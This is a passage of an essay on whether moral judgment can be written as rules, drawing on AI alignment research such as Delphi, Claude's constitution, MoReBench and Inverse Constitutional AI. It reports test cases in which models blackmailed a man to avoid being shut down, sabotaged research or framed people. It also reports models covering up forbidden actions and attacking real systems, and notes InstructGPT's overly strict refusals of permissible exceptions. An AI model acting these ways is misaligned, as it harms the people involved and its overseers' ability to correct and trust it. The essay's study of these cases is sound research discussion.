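Jin and colleagues think people decide such cases by asking what the rule is for, whether breaking it would defeat that purpose, and who would gain or lose. A queue is meant to share something out in an orderly way and treat everyone's claim as equal, so a man who has already waited at a deli and been handed the wrong order can go back to the front. The quiet girl's jump would ruin the art, so her quietness doesn't excuse her, though it might have if the camp had made the rule to prevent noise. Anyone writing down the exceptions to "no cannonballs" would need to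 know why the camp had the rule, just as a confessor judging loans needed to know why the Church condemned usury.

The models of 2022 did badly. An early version of Delphi was right 61% of the time, the same as a program that always answered "no" would have been. On the queue cases, Delphi scored the same as a program that refuses everyone, including the diabetic. Training on more than a million verdicts had taught it that cutting in line is wrong, but not when it is acceptable.

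InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was right 64% of the time, and nearly all its errors came from being too strict. When asked to explain its answers, it usually quoted the rule and ignored the new facts. For example, it would ban cannonballs to protect the art class even on a day when there was no art class. The researchers then had it answer questions about the rule's purpose and the harms and benefits before giving a verdict. This raised its accuracy only to 66% but made its errors much less one-sided.

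Models have improved a lot since then. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) put 500 moral questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, which newer models have since overtaken. Each agreed with the majority of human judges on 88% or 89% of the questions. The questions most like the queue cases asked whether someone had a reasonable excuse for not doing a duty, and on those the models scored between 88% and 94%. The human judges agreed with one another about 88% of the time overall, so a test of this kind can hardly show any further improvement.

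### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

The AI company Anthropic has taken the second approach with its model, Claude. It has written a "constitution" of about 20,000 words that describes the values and character it wants Claude to have. In February 2026, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell discussed in *Scaling Laws* how the company uses the document in training. Amanda Askell leads that part of Claude's development at Anthropic.

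Anthropic explains in the constitution why it mostly relies on judgment instead of firm rules. It accepts that rules make a model's behavior easier to predict and violations easier to spot, and that they make it harder for a clever user to talk the model into something bad. But nobody can foresee every situation, and a model may do harm if it follows a rule where the rule no longer serves its purpose. Seo and Thorson, in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, retell a story by the playwright Jean Kerr that makes the same point. Before a dinner party, she gave her sons a list of things not to do, but she hadn't thought to forbid eating the daisies on the table.

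Anthropic's other reason concerns how models learn. If it trained Claude to always recommend professional help when someone talks about their feelings, even when this wouldn't help them, Claude might learn the broader and worse lesson that protecting itself matters more than the person it is talking to. Particularists have a similar worry about what rules do to people.

The constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions, for example on helping anyone make weapons that could kill huge numbers of people. Anthropic thinks mistakes there would be so serious that a predictable rule is worth having even if it is occasionally wrong. The result looks rather like Aristotle's ethics as Kraut reads it, which always forbids a handful of acts and leaves a great deal to trained judgment.

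Outside those prohibitions, nobody could apply the constitution mechanically. Its guidance that Claude should be honest and care about people takes some moral understanding to apply in a given conversation. The document can be as short as it is because a language model has already learned from human writing how people use words like "honest". Similarly, Irwin's baker can follow the note "bake until it looks done" if he has seen plenty of bread.

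### Teaching a model the reasons

Training a model on a document might only teach it to recite the document. Researchers at Anthropic could check this using earlier tests, in which AI models had behaved very badly in invented dilemmas. In one test, the model read emails revealing that a man called Kyle was about to wipe it and that he was having an affair, and some models tried to use the affair to blackmail him.

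In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behaviour out of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often the model chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Rate of bad behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its decision in terms of its values | About 3% |
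| Conversations in which a person faces a dilemma and the AI gives good advice | About 1% |
| The same kind of conversations, without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | 19% |

The AI behaves well in all the examples used for the second and third rows. The main difference is that in the third row's examples it thinks more about what is right, which helped far more than showing the right action alone. This suggests that the Yale psychologists who interviewed Army officers may have been right to end each of their rules with a "because".

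The conversations about advice were the least like the test, since Claude itself faces no temptation in them. For instance, a person might ask about reaching a reasonable goal by evading the people who are supposed to check on him. Yet these conversations worked as well as a set of blackmail-style dilemmas 28 times as large, and the resulting model also did better in a broader check for bad behaviour. To make the training conversations, Claude wrote a reply and then revised it using the relevant part of the constitution. The last row shows that most of the benefit disappeared without this revision based on written principles.

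In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not written to address blackmail.

This is good evidence that models can learn from written reasons, but much weaker evidence that written reasons settle hard questions, because hardly anyone thinks an AI should blackmail Kyle. The models had to learn to act on a judgment that most people would make at once. An experiment using the polio study, on which the Belmont commissioners could not agree, would be a very different test. Anthropic was also testing its own models, and Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out bad behaviour in situations they didn't try.

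Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models first on documents about a written statement of principles, and then on examples of good behaviour. Two models that had seen the same examples could end up with different values if the earlier documents had been about different principles. McDowell's pupil, who wrote 1004 after 1000, had also seen only correct examples. In this experiment, the written principles affected how a model went on from its examples.

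At the end of the year, Jack Lindsey, who works on understanding what happens inside Anthropic's models, was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave well, often generalises poorly. Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in a narrow range of situations. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

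The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues also found that the obvious training, practice on dilemmas like those in the test, carried over poorly to new situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. They then reported the methods that worked best, while Lindsey was describing the general state of things and belongs to a team that spends much of its time investigating failures.

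A model can also describe its code accurately without fully applying it in its own answers. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers to "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?" Similarly, Australian special forces soldiers could have passed an exam on the law of war without being committed to it.

### Getting principles back out of verdicts

If training can put principles into a model, perhaps a model can also find the principles in a pile of human choices. Arduin Findeis and colleagues proposed a way of doing this in 2024, called Inverse Constitutional AI. The input is a collection of paired answers in which somebody has marked the better answer of each pair. The method then goes like this:

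1. A language model suggests principles that might explain each choice, such as "prefer the answer that admits uncertainty".
2. A program groups similar suggestions together and keeps one from each group.
3. The model checks how often each remaining principle picks the answer that the person picked.
4. The best few principles become the constitution.
5. A model that has only the constitution and the unmarked pairs tries to reproduce the original choices.

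The method works well on choices that researchers generated from a few principles of their own. It works less well on real people's choices, which a handful of principles can only partly reproduce. Different short lists of principles may also fit the same choices about equally well, so a good fit doesn't show that people were using those principles. Many of the choices have little to do with morality, because people often prefer an answer for being clear or brief.

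The recovered principles are in plain English, which makes them much easier to criticise than Delphi's verdicts or GenEth's lists of minimum scores. But the last step is an easy test of them, because the model that applies "choose the kinder answer" already has a good idea of what people call kind. If the model reproduces the choices, that shows the list is useful to a reader who already shares most of the code, but the callous accountant might do much worse with it.

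*MoReBench* (2025) took nearly the opposite approach, using a large number of very specific criteria written by experts. Fifty-three people with training in moral philosophy, most of whom had doctorates, wrote down what good reasoning about particular dilemmas should include or avoid. In one dilemma, someone must decide whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show she cares. In another, an AI research assistant could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules.

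Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria, each weighted from −3, for something that badly damages the reasoning, to 3, for something critically important. A second expert reviewed every list. A grader checks which criteria an answer meets. When two people did this independently, they agreed closely.

The criteria are meant to assess the reasoning without dictating the conclusion, and a small test suggests they do. Experts wrote careful arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas, and the two sides averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be chance. So philosophers can agree fairly well on what someone should consider before deciding whether to eat the meal, and write it down, while leaving the decision open. The Belmont commissioners did the same in their advice on risky research with children.

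The 1,000 dilemmas have 23,018 criteria, or about 23 each. The criteria are explicit, but those for the friend's dinner don't help with the scarce medicine, and the next dilemma will need a new list. An expert has to judge what matters in a dilemma before she can write its list. If she could state how she does that, she would come much closer to codifying her moral judgment than the whole collection does.

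On *MoReBench*, larger models and models that were better at mathematics were not necessarily better at moral reasoning. The models also reasoned better in some philosophical traditions than in others, and favoured Bentham's utilitarianism and Kant's ethics.

### The same verdict for different reasons

*MoReBench* grades a model's reasoning against a list of criteria. Machidon and colleagues compared models' reasons directly with those of ordinary people. Three people from a group of five with a broadly Central European background judged each question. For many questions, the people and the models also had to pick reasons from a list of ten based on Ross's duties, including harm, truthfulness, keeping promises and respect.

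The researchers compared two sets of reasons by dividing the number of reasons in both sets by the number in at least one. If one judge picks harm and promise-keeping and another picks harm and respect, they share one reason out of three, which gives 0.33. Identical sets would give 1.

| Who is being compared | Everyday wrongs | Duties and excuses |
|---|---|---|
| People with other people | 0.42 | 0.27 |
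| People with models | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| The three leading models with each other | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The second row also includes four smaller models. Machidon and colleagues conclude that a model can agree with people's verdicts without sharing their reasons. That is true, but it is just as striking that people shared each other's reasons barely more than they shared the models', as the first row shows. Similarly, the members of the Belmont commission agreed on what to recommend but disagreed about why.

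Low overlap doesn't necessarily mean anyone is wrong. Breaking a promise to a friend can be hurtful and disrespectful as well as a breach of trust, and two judges may each mention the part that struck them most. Still, the models' choices differed from people's in a consistent direction. When a duty was at stake, people gave promise-keeping more often than any other reason, and it made up 27% of all the reasons they picked. Models gave it much less often, and gave harm, respect and justice more often.

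Models also tended to classify excuses as morally wrong when people considered them irrelevant. In one question, somebody is asked whether he is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth and answers, "No because I stole this car." Everyone rejected the excuse. Two of the three people classified it as irrelevant, since stealing a car has no bearing on whether you owe the toll, but every model classified it as morally wrong. In another, a man says he needn't walk the dog because he walked it yesterday. All three people called this irrelevant, while several models called it morally wrong.

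Different reasons for the same judgment could lead to different judgments in a new case. A judge who rejects the car thief's excuse as irrelevant will also reject "No because I'm wearing a hat," but a judge who only objects to the theft has no reason to. In practice, a good model that cited only the theft would still reject the hat excuse, so its stated reason probably doesn't fully explain its judgments.

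People in the trolley experiments had the same trouble explaining their judgments, and the problem may be getting worse in models. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anyone who reads a model's explanations to learn its moral principles will therefore see less of what produced its verdicts.

### What a good match can show

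A language model is a finite set of instructions that a computer with no moral sense can carry out. In that limited sense, engineers have built something that the uncodifiability thesis might seem to rule out, at least for about nine in ten ordinary questions. But the instructions are for doing arithmetic with numbers, 11 billion of them in Delphi's case, and none of those numbers is a rule about promises or queues. People could not teach the numbers to a child or use them to object to what a hospital had done.

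The match does support Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument that right acts share a pattern. What the models learned from old cases carried over to many new ones, though nobody has managed to state what they learned. The number of correct verdicts doesn't show whether a model compares each case with thousands of familiar ones, as Dancy thought people might, or contains a few neat principles that nobody has yet found.

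McDowell could accept all this. He thought moral judgment depends on reactions that people share, and the models learned from an immense amount of writing by people who share them. The wording of the questions also contained much of the moral judgment already, as in "Helping a friend spread fake news". To test whether right acts share a non-moral pattern, researchers would have to describe acts without words like "fake", "cheat" or "steal" and see whether the model still judged them correctly.

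People who agree on a finite set of cases can also disagree about the next one. Seo and Thorson, following Wittgenstein, hold that whether someone is following a rule depends on a community that can correct them, and in ethics people may not agree on which community that is. Delphi's makers chose American crowdworkers to supply the judgments, and Anthropic wrote its own document of principles.

A new case may differ from the test cases in ways nobody thought to mention. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) imagine a self-driving car in a tunnel that must either hit three pedestrians or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger. People judge that it should swerve. Later, a real car is in a slightly wider tunnel, where it could instead scrape along the wall, with some risk of injuring the passenger and seriously injuring one pedestrian. A model that had matched every verdict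 about the first tunnel would still have to predict what those people would say about the second, and they might not have a ready answer themselves.
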